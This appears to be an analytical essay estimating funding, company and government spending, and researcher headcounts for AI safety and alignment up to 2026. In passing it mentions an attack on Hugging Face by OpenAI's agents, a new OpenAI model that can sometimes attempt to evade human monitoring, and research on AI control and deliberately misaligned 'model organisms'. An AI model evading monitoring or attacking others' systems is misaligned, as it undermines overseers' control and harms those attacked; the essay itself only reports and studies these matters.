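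Coefficient's figure for 2025 combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and some of the $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI. But the public database omits some AI grants. Coefficient says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. That is more than the database shows for the entire AI fund, even though Coefficient's list doesn't mention policy.

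The same problem is worse in 2026. By mid-October the two funds' databases listed $287 million in grants for the year, less than the $352 million Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The databases omitted three grants totaling $240 million that Coefficient announced elsewhere, including $160 million to Resolution. Coefficient says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in this area in 2026. This is the best-supported large figure in the table, though outsiders can trace only about half of it to particular grants.

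SFF's figure is also fairly firm. SFF published its recommendations in September, and after small revisions they came to 115 grants worth $63.1 million by mid-October. But a published recommendation doesn't guarantee payment. SFF withdrew one in early October because of public statements by the intended recipient.

The other figures are harder to confirm. Earlier in 2026, the expected figure for Longview was $350 million, because a total on its website had risen by $177 million in the first half of the year. The November figure of $200 million comes from the deleted hiring page. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its areas, including animal welfare. Astralis said in August that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million, but its website gives no totals.

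### How much of the jump is real

By Coefficient's own figures, its AI safety giving roughly doubled in a year, from $168 million to $351 million. Comparing the count for 2024 with the bulletin gives a more than sixfold increase, from $63.6 million to $409 million. The extra factor of about three comes from grants missing from the 2024 count and a wider definition in the bulletin's 2025 count.

The further rise to $1 billion in 2026 is probably real growth in commitments, because Coefficient is comparing its own totals for the same kinds of work. Its grants have also become larger. Its AI fund's 189 grants in 2025 averaged $1.7 million, while the 75 it had listed for 2026 by October averaged $3.2 million. Coefficient's giving to all causes grew by over 50 percent in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so AI safety has been taking a growing share of its budget.

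Other funders grew less. SFF's totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Its 2026 total is almost twice as high because Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a second donor. Tallinn's share of this year's main round is $34.1 million. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna already supply most of Coefficient's money. The Long-Term Future Fund shrank from $5 million or $6 million a year to about $1 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026.

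### The series and its total

| Period | Low | High | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2013 | $3 million | $11 million | Estimated spending |
| 2014 | $1.75 million | $1.75 million | Spending |
| 2015 | $3 million | $3.3 million | Spending |
| 2016 | $5 million | $6.6 million | Spending |
| 2017 | $8.5 million | $10.5 million | Forecast spending |
| 2018–2022 | $280 million | $390 million | Grants awarded |
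| 2023 | $80 million | $80 million | Grants awarded |
| 2024 | $88 million | $250 million | Grants awarded |
| 2025 | $400 million | $570 million | Grants awarded |
| 2026 | $600 million | $1.85 billion | Grants traced so far (low), expected giving (high) |
| Total | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion | |

The low figures for 2015 to 2017 leave out a rough allowance for company researchers. For 2025, the low figure uses Coefficient's own $351 million and adds only four funders whose grants are mostly for AI safety. The high figure adds $7 million from FLI to the bulletin's table.

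The high total could still be too low. If Open Philanthropy's database missed as large a share of its AI safety grants in earlier years as it did in 2024, the total would rise by about $550 million.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of AI safety grants that offers a partial check on the series here. *Announcing Trace* put its total at $2.8 billion in August 2026, which had grown to $3.5 billion by November. Some of that increase came from new grants and some from older records that Trace added. Manifund warns that AI sorts most of the grants by cause and that some funders' totals are guesses. For example, Trace lists $47 million for one fund, but identified grants make up only 9 percent of that. Trace and the series here also share many records, so they are not independent.

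Much of the money is still unspent. If a typical grant lasts two years and starts in the middle of the year it is awarded, then by the end of 2026 recipients will have spent three quarters of the money awarded in 2025 and a quarter of the money awarded in 2026. Total spending since 2000 would then be between $0.9 billion and $1.6 billion. This range is fairer to compare with past estimates than the total awarded, and it depends much less on what funders hope to give in the last weeks of 2026.

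### How much went to technical alignment research

The funders' totals combine alignment with the rest of AI safety. The two were easy to separate in 2014, when about half the money went to MIRI, which did technical research, and half to the Future of Humanity Institute, which mostly studied strategy. The field has since broadened considerably. Coefficient's largest categories include security and training programmes. Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, while Astralis funds governance work and international cooperation in Asia and Europe. Schmidt Sciences, which gave $10 million to 27 academic research projects in 2025, is unusual in funding mainly technical work.

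A reasonable guess is that technical research received a quarter to a half of the total. If so, donors would have spent between $230 million and $820 million on it since 2000. That range still includes research that only partly concerns a model's aims, such as better tests of what models can do.

Some questions that MIRI considered central still receive very little funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people. In 2026 its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it paid another $75,000 in prizes for existing work. The total, $207,000, is about a hundredth of one percent of what donors expected to give to AI safety that year. Other funders may have supported similar work under broader headings.

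### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

The best-known total from a critic of the field is larger than the estimate of spending. In November 2025 Fortune reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture, had traced more than $1 billion for work on "existential risk" from AI to a small circle of donors. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. In her October 2026 map, the figure is $2.879 billion.

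Weiss-Blatt was studying influence, and she has documented hundreds of groups that support strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. David Sacks cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. In a study of influence, money for campaigning matters as much as money for research, and a large gift can matter before anyone spends it. A total of what alignment has cost should exclude campaign money and unspent gifts.

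Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency to FLI in 2021 was worth about $665 million on paper, which would be almost a quarter of $2.879 billion. FLI could probably not have sold it for that much, and one rough estimate assumed that it would fetch $300 million. FLI's published grants came to only $7 million in 2025, though it also runs its own programmes. Bankman-Fried's donations are also hard to count, because recipients had to return some of them after the bankruptcy.

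The rise from "more than $1 billion" to $2.879 billion in eleven months is too large to be a year's spending. It is about as much as the bulletin's funders expect to commit in 2026. Some of it may be new commitments, and some may be older money not counted in the first figure.

### Money from AI company shareholders

Donors have not yet given the largest sums under discussion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Ben Smith in an interview that he expects new wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith, 2026). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes the figure as a modelled projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI both selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so.

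The $40 billion is a forecast of annual giving to all causes, and none of it is earmarked for AI safety. Two percent of it would be $800 million a year, less than Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. If donors gave 10 percent to AI safety, the $4 billion they gave in one year would exceed everything they have committed to it since 2000.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made more definite commitments. It planned to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year. The magazine Inside Philanthropy reported that, by late September 2026, the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million and paid out nearly $200 million. Grants count towards the $1 billion target once the foundation approves them, even if it has not yet paid them.

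Much of this money is not for safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism, following a similar $50 million fund in 2025. The programme closest to AI safety, AI resilience, covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients.

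The bulletin's $250 million for the foundation is more than the foundation had paid out for all purposes by late September. Counting that figure as 2026 safety spending would be a mistake. At least $130 million of it is earmarked for AI resilience, and an unknown amount of that is for making models safe.

Some pledges to AI safety have gone unpaid. The Navigation Fund, a foundation created by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced that it would give $20 million a year. It seems not to have given the money and has removed the figure from its website. Other pledges are spread over several years. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year.

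AI shares have already helped pay for some of the field. Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two major funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's page on the organisation. Coefficient, by contrast, gives its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. Any profit will therefore pay for mosquito nets rather than safety research.

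Shares can also lose value before their owners give anything away. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people familiar with the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed more than 10 percent. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also depend heavily on AI investments. If so, a crash would reduce existing donors' giving as well as the money expected from new ones.

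## What AI companies and governments have spent

AI companies probably now spend more on safety than all donors combined, but they publish too little for outsiders to know the amount. Governments spend far less and are more open about it.

### What the companies disclose

None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appears to publish an alignment budget. The best chance of seeing one came on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September.

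These figures cover the whole company. American accounting rules require a company to report its research and development expense but not to divide it by purpose, so Anthropic did not have to report safety spending separately. Nolan does not mention a separate safety figure, though the filing runs to more than 300 pages and may contain one. Anthropic's *S-1* gives more detail about governance. It describes a trust that can elect a majority of the directors and whose members have expertise in AI safety and other fields.

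Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was downplaying its "willingness to pay real costs for safety". A company selling shares has a reason to do so, since investors may see safety as an expense that earns nothing. The lack of a prominent figure for safety spending is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic spends little on it.

Anthropic had disclosed more a month earlier, in a September post titled *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

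Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The company plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. For now, the 6 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, based on its own definition of safety work.

OpenAI has disclosed less about its spending. Its 2023 pledge was for 20 percent of a stock of compute whose size it didn't disclose. It announces grants to outside researchers, such as a $10 million programme in December 2023, but these are small compared with what it spends on its own research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's S-1, expects OpenAI to sell shares next year, so a public filing may come soon.

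Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reports a single total for research spending across the whole group. It was about $49 billion in 2024, including work on phones, search and self-driving cars.

### Estimating a safety budget from outside

Outsiders usually estimate a company's safety spending by multiplying the number of safety staff by the average salary, then doubling the result to cover benefits, offices and other expenses. The doubling is a rule of thumb from nonprofits' tax returns. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, another alignment nonprofit. In about 2023, this method gave an estimate of $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture combined, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

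The method misses most of the compute. Alignment researchers at a large AI company train models, run experiments on them and search their internal workings, all of which takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. An estimate for a company like Anthropic therefore needs a second term:

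safety spending = (safety staff × cost per person) + (operating costs × share spent on research compute × share of that compute used for safety)

The filing implies that Anthropic's operating costs were $17.0 billion in the first half of 2026. The other four inputs have to be guessed, some more reliably than others.

Anthropic has 5,300 employees. If 3 to 10 percent of them work on safety, that is 160 to 530 people, and the estimate here uses 300. Their cost per person is probably high because they receive shares. Nolan reports that Anthropic's six-month operating loss of $693 million becomes a profit of $1.6 billion without stock compensation and non-cash charitable gifts, so those two items came to about $2.3 billion. If nearly all of that was stock, the average employee received more than $400,000 worth in those six months. A reasonable middle figure for the full cost of a safety researcher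 is $1 million a year, with a range of $500,000 to $1.5 million.

Research compute plausibly accounts for 20 to 50 percent of operating costs, because the rest has to cover serving customers, sales and staff. The midpoint of 35 percent gives about $6 billion. The only evidence for the share of research compute that goes to safety is Anthropic's figure of 6 percent. That figure covers one week, so the range used here is 3 to 12 percent.

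With the middle figures, staff cost $150 million for the half-year and compute costs $357 million, for a total of about $510 million. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 160 | 300 | 530 | $440 million to $620 million |
| Cost per person per year | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million | $430 million to $580 million |
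| Research compute as a share of operating costs | 20% | 35% | 50% | $350 million to $660 million |
| Safety's share of research compute | 3% | 6% | 12% | $330 million to $860 million |
| All four together | | | | $140 million to $1.4 billion |

The share of compute used for safety matters most to the estimate. A full year's figure from Anthropic would narrow the estimate more than a complete list of the company's safety staff would.

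Even the low total is large for this field. On the middle estimate, one company spent about 30 to 60 percent as much in six months as the whole field will have spent in donors' money since 2000, which is $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion.

If the fourth quarter resembles the third and the shares going to safety stay the same, Anthropic's safety spending for 2026 comes to about $1.4 billion. That is more than double the $510 million for the first half, because Anthropic's costs rose quickly. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which implies costs of about $15 billion, compared with $14.7 billion for the whole first half on the same adjusted basis.

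OpenAI and DeepMind haven't published the share of compute they use for safety, so their spending can't be estimated in the same way. If each spends 20% to 100% as much as Anthropic, the three companies' total for 2026 is roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. Both that percentage range and the Anthropic figure are guesses, so the real total could easily be outside this range.

### Where safety ends and the product begins

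All of this assumes that a company can tell which of its work is safety work, but often it can't, or at least two sensible employees would disagree about what counts.

Training from human feedback is the clearest case of spending that serves both safety and profit. It makes a model follow instructions and refuse some harmful ones, and it also makes the model something people will pay for. A company with no interest in safety would still buy most of this training. Researchers could use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to discover that a model is pursuing a hidden aim, but engineers can also use it to find out why the model keeps failing at a task. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, protects both the public and the company, which avoids embarrassment and lawsuits.

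One way to measure safety spending without arguing about motives is to count only the work a company would not have done anyway. By that test, much of the spending on human feedback is product development. But nobody can observe what a company would have spent if it had cared less about safety.

Researchers who want to slow AI development face the same problem when they try to define capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define the work that makes AI more capable, so that a law or agreement could restrict the compute it uses. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to capture what truly improves capabilities. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, because companies would have a reason to relabel their activities. A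 definition this broad produces a low figure for safety. A company reporting on its own safety work has an incentive to count more of its work as safety, so its figure is more likely to be high.

The effect on the total can be large. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor check it. In their hypothetical disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 4 percent to other research such as safety, and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, models that screen for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers.

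Suppose that a company with those shares spends $10 billion a year on compute, that half of its safety research concerns the models' aims, and that a tenth of its capabilities research is training from human feedback. Both fractions are arbitrary.

| What counts as safety | Share of compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the models' aims | 2% | $200 million |
| All safety research | 4% | $400 million |
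| The same plus safeguard classifiers | 8% | $800 million |
| The same plus training from human feedback | 14.4% | $1.44 billion |

The broadest total is seven times the narrowest, although the company does the same work in each row. The narrow definition would cut the estimate for Anthropic by about half. The broad one could raise it well above the highest figure given earlier, depending on what Anthropic already includes in its 6 percent.

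An auditor would help more with false reporting than with definitions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the longer version of the proposal, argues that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be good enough for a cap on capabilities research, which takes most of a company's compute. But if the error is a share of all compute, it is larger than all the compute used for safety research in the paper's example.

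### A billion dollars for cyberdefence

Some of the money that companies pledge in response to safety worries does not fund alignment research. In September 2026 OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, technical support and training. The programme will first help American operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water utilities and community banks. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) connects the pledge to the scrutiny that followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

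Some of the pledged billion dollars of discounted security software belongs in a total for AI safety as a whole, because a water utility that has fixed its software is harder for a criminal or a misaligned AI to attack. But none of it is alignment spending. OpenAI acknowledged at about the same time that its new model, Astra, can sometimes attempt to evade human monitoring, and the discounted software won't prevent that.

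The pledge may also cost OpenAI less than $1 billion. If the company values the access at its normal prices, and spends 40 cents serving customers for each dollar it charges, $1 billion of free access would cost it $400 million. Counting the full $1 billion as alignment spending would add about as much to a tracker's 2026 total as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in the whole year.

### Government programmes

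Governments publish their budgets, so the main difficulty is deciding what to include. Britain has made the largest commitments to public bodies and programmes devoted to AI safety.

| Programme | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute | £100 million at first, later about £66 million a year | April 2023 |
| US National Science Foundation, safe learning systems | $20 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $5 million | 2023 and 2024 |
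| UK Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024 |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million | 2024 |
| UK grants for systemic AI safety | £8.5 million | May 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | November 2024 |
| The Alignment Project | £15 million, later £27 million | July 2025, February 2026 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Late 2025 |

The UK AI Security Institute mainly tests models and studies the risks they pose, although it also does alignment research. It runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that gives grants to outside researchers. The fund is one of the few public programmes that focus on alignment in the narrow sense, but part of its money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million when the total rose to £27 million. Some of the public share comes from the institute, so adding the fund to the institute's budget would count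 that money twice.

Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds research with a high risk of failure. The programme supports work on mathematical guarantees that an AI's actions will stay within set limits. It is closer to alignment than most of the others because such guarantees, if they became practical, could let people use an AI for some tasks without trusting its aims. The £59 million is the programme's budget, and the agency may not spend all of it.

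The US National Science Foundation's programme was small for a body with an annual budget of about $8 billion. The US government gave its AI Safety Institute $10 million in 2024, then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and shifted its focus towards standards and national security.

The programmes in the table total a little under $500 million, counting the overlapping money once and assuming that the British institute spent its first £100 million by early 2025 and £66 million in each of the next two financial years. On the middle estimate, Anthropic spent about the same amount on safety in the first half of 2026. The three programmes closest to alignment research (the Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI and the National Science Foundation's grants) account for about $130 million, including the private contributions.

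A broader definition of safety spending raises the government total, just as it raises a company's. In 2022 Britain announced £117 million for centres that train doctoral students in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of their subjects, along with health, agriculture, defence and the creative industries. Including all £117 million would add about $150 million to the total, but most of the students will never do work that a safety researcher would count as safety research.

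### Safety as a share of AI spending

Writers who think society neglects AI safety often compare spending on it with all spending on AI. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing could reach $3.1 billion a month. One month at that rate would be about twice the highest estimate of total donor spending on AI safety since 2000.

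Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024. Counts of outside funding for AI safety that year run from $111 million to roughly $250 million. With $32 million added for the companies' own safety staff, spending on safety equaled between 0.06 and 0.11 percent of corporate investment in AI.

Safety spending for 2026 comes to about $3 billion to $6 billion, made up of $0.6 billion to $1.85 billion in expected giving, $2 billion to $4 billion from companies and perhaps $0.1 billion from governments. At the start of the year, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast combined capital spending of about $500 billion, mostly for data centres and chips. The safety total is 0.6 to 1.2 percent of that.

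The 2024 and 2026 estimates measure different things, so they don't show that safety's share has grown tenfold in two years. The 2026 estimate includes the compute that companies use for safety research, while the 2024 estimate leaves most of it out. The AI Index also counts acquisitions, which build nothing, whereas the 2026 comparison covers only three companies' capital budgets. Both comparisons do support the weaker conclusion that safety receives a very small part of the money going into AI.

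The share spent on safety also depends on the total it is compared with. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The leading developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs applications such as advertising systems and does nothing to create the highly capable models that alignment researchers worry about. Comparing safety spending with the leading developers' research budgets is fairer and gives a larger share. The 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety is many times safety's share of world investment, though well below the third of research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for.

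Long-term commitments are a particularly bad comparison for one year of safety research, because they make the research look smaller than it is. Fried puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, but the company will pay these sums over several years.

A rising ratio of safety to capabilities compute need not mean much more safety research either. In a second invented disclosure, Larsen and Dean show what might happen if a company moved compute away from capabilities research. The share for capabilities falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share for safety and similar research rises from 4 to 11 percent. The company goes from using 16 times as much compute on capabilities as on safety to using less than twice as much, but its safety compute doesn't even triple. Most of the improvement in the ratio comes from cutting capabilities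 research, which may be just what a regulator wants but doesn't itself add any alignment research.

Research output also grows more slowly than compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45, so doubling the compute while keeping the same researchers raises output by about 37 percent. The model describes research on improving AI, and alignment research may respond differently to added compute. If it responds similarly, a company that doubles its safety compute can report a much larger budget while getting only about a third more research.

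## How many people have worked on the problem

In early 2011 the Singularity Institute was paying at least four people, only some of whom did research on Friendly AI. In 2015 the whole field had perhaps 30 people. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022, while Vox reported about 50 in 2020.

Estimates of how many people worked on the problem disagreed, even though the field was small enough to list everyone by name. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. The estimate relied on a public database that, according to one critic, left out several well-known researchers and whole organisations.

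### McAleese's counts

Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed headcounts. He estimated that there were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents in 2022, with non-technical work including policy, governance and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* raised the figures to about 600 and 500.

Both times he listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. In 2022 he used staff pages, publications and LinkedIn, and asked some employees. He also looked up everyone who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. That added some 80 independent researchers, trainees and academics who weren't on any organisation's list. In 2025 he searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive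 guess".

The 2025 technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. The largest entry is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50. Fifteen university groups account for about 130. Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) and OpenAI (15) together account for 85. To count company staff, McAleese looked at research agendas and published work and tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that this could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time.

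Readers said some counts were too low and others too high. One thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed, and that the list largely omitted Chinese institutions and academics who work on safety without calling it that. The list also counts 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. In 2022, McAleese had cut his figure for the centre to 4 after similar criticism, so some of the fivefold growth in non-technical staff comes from more generous counting.

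The growth rate for technical staff is uncertain too. McAleese fitted a curve to his data and got 21 percent a year, but he assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. For example, he counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals gives 26 percent a year, but the 2025 search was wider, which makes growth look faster than it was.

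Another reader noticed that McAleese's new estimates for past years were always higher than the old ones, and suggested that he was still missing enough people to raise the total by 50 to 100 percent. That would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from his change of model, which is true but doesn't explain the organisations he had missed.

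### Company staff in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count for 2026. If the technical field kept growing at 21 to 26 percent a year, his method would give about 750 FTEs.

A more recent count comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

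Two counts of OpenAI's safety researchers, taken six months apart, put the number at 15 and 200. Hiring can't explain much of the difference. "Safety staff" can include people who write usage policies, test products before release or handle abusive users, and Mentat points out that the column doesn't define its number. If 3.4 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked on safety, the company would have 180 safety staff, near the bottom of the range used above to estimate its safety spending. Using 180 instead of 300 would lower that half-year estimate by about $60 million.

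The companies could settle this question by publishing their staff numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked them for the approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff on each safety team, with immediate product safety counted separately from longer-term research. In its answer, Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams and linked to their web pages, but gave no numbers.

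Trainees are another large group that a count of organisations mostly leaves out. AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. If each works full-time for three months, they contribute 500 to 625 researcher-years, nearly as much as everyone on McAleese's technical list. This estimate is generous because many trainees are beginners and some programmes are part-time, but it shows that the total effort counted depends heavily on who qualifies as a researcher.

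### Papers at machine-learning conferences

Counting published papers provides a check that doesn't depend on a list of organisations. In 2026 a small project gathered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to sort them by title and abstract into four groups: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the AI safety group.

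| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's technical headcount only doubled. The rise in papers came partly from growth in the conferences, which accepted two and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, and partly from a sixfold rise in safety's share of those papers.

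Most of that rise came from people outside the organisations usually associated with AI safety. The project searched the papers for affiliations with, or thanks to, a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 it could check from 2026. The number of papers without a link therefore rose from 4 to about 800. A professor whose students study how to trick language models into giving harmful answers might publish several of these papers and never appear in McAleese's count.

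The subject also became more mainstream. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Both interest researchers who only want better language models, so it is unclear how many of these papers would exist without concern about AI safety. The classifier also had to separate safety from topics such as reliability, a boundary the project itself considers fuzzy.

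Some of the work closest to the original worry hardly appears in the conference data. The project found only 9 papers in eight years on AI control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned model could do, and 5 on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Much of this research is published as blog posts, reports and preprints, which the data don't include.

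If each 2025 paper took one researcher-year in total, which is only a guess, the papers represent 744 researcher-years. If the 2026 proportion also held in 2025, people without a visible link to the safety organisations contributed about 600 of those. Adding them to McAleese's 604 would roughly double the technical field, which matches the top of the range his reader suggested.

### Researcher-years since 2000

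These counts are good enough for a rough total of the technical work. The figures before 2015 are guesses based on the Singularity Institute's size, with some allowance for the Future of Humanity Institute. Figures for years between counts are interpolated assuming steady percentage growth.

| Period | Average technical FTEs | Researcher-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 3 | 33 | Guess |
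| 2011–2014 | 12 | 48 | Guess |
| 2015–2017 | 30 | 90 | Recollection for 2015, Todd for 2017 |
| 2018–2021 | 108 | 430 | Growth from 30 in 2017 to 300 in 2022 |
| 2022–2025 | 440 | 1,760 | McAleese's counts, with growth from 300 to 604 |
| 2026 | 750 | 750 | McAleese's count plus a year's growth |
| Total | | 3,100 | |

About 70 percent of the total dates from 2023 or later. The early years are the hardest to estimate, but they have little effect on the total. Tripling the estimate for the years before 2015 would add only 160 researcher-years.

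The total depends far more on who counts as a technical researcher. Todd counted 100 in 2022, while McAleese counted 300. Starting from Todd's figure and assuming the same growth afterwards, the total would be about 1,200 researcher-years. If McAleese missed half the field throughout, the total would be 6,200.

Non-technical work adds roughly 2,000 researcher-years, bringing the total for AI safety to about 5,100. This assumes 30 percent annual growth up to 2022 and again in 2026, and uses McAleese's totals for the years in between. Rethink Priorities' rough count of 3.1 million hours by autumn 2022 comes to 1,550 researcher-years, at 2,000 hours a year. The method used here gives about 1,330 to the end of 2022. The two estimates are consistent, but both are so rough that this could be luck.

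### Cost per researcher

Dividing what donors paid by the number of people gives a crude cost per researcher. The figures for 2025 and 2026 use the same method of spreading grants over time as the earlier estimate of total donor spending.

| Year | Donor money spent | FTEs, technical and other | Cost per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.0 million to $3.3 million | 30 | $100,000 to $110,000 |
| 2025 | $164 million to $288 million | 1,100 | $150,000 to $260,000 |
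| 2026 | $372 million to $810 million | 1,400 | $270,000 to $580,000 |

The 2015 figure of $110,000 is about $150,000 in 2025 dollars, which is the bottom of the 2025 range. The real cost per person may therefore have barely changed, or it may have risen by up to three quarters. The 2025 count also includes about 250 people at companies and government bodies, whom donors don't pay. Leaving them out raises the 2025 figure to between $190,000 and $335,000.

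The cost per person appears to rise more steeply in 2026, partly because some organisations are paying higher salaries and buying more computing. But the 2026 headcount is extrapolated from past growth, so if the new money has already brought in many more people, the true figure is lower than the table shows.

The companies spend much more per person. The middle estimate for Anthropic is about $510 million in six months for 300 safety staff, or $3.4 million per person per year, of which $2.4 million is compute. With 180 staff, it would be about $5 million per person per year.

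### What a researcher-year now buys

The amount of research done in a researcher-year has always varied from person to person. A reader of McAleese's 2022 count cited Price's law, a rule of thumb that the square root of the number of people in a field produce half of its output. In a field of 400 people, 20 would produce half. Hiring another 20 people at random would increase the headcount by 5 percent but would probably increase the research by much less.

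In 2012 a forecaster could assume that a year of research meant a year of one person's thinking, with a computer that cost little compared with the salary. A year of research at a large company today also involves millions of dollars' worth of compute and AI agents that use it, so counting the two years as equal leaves out most of what changed.

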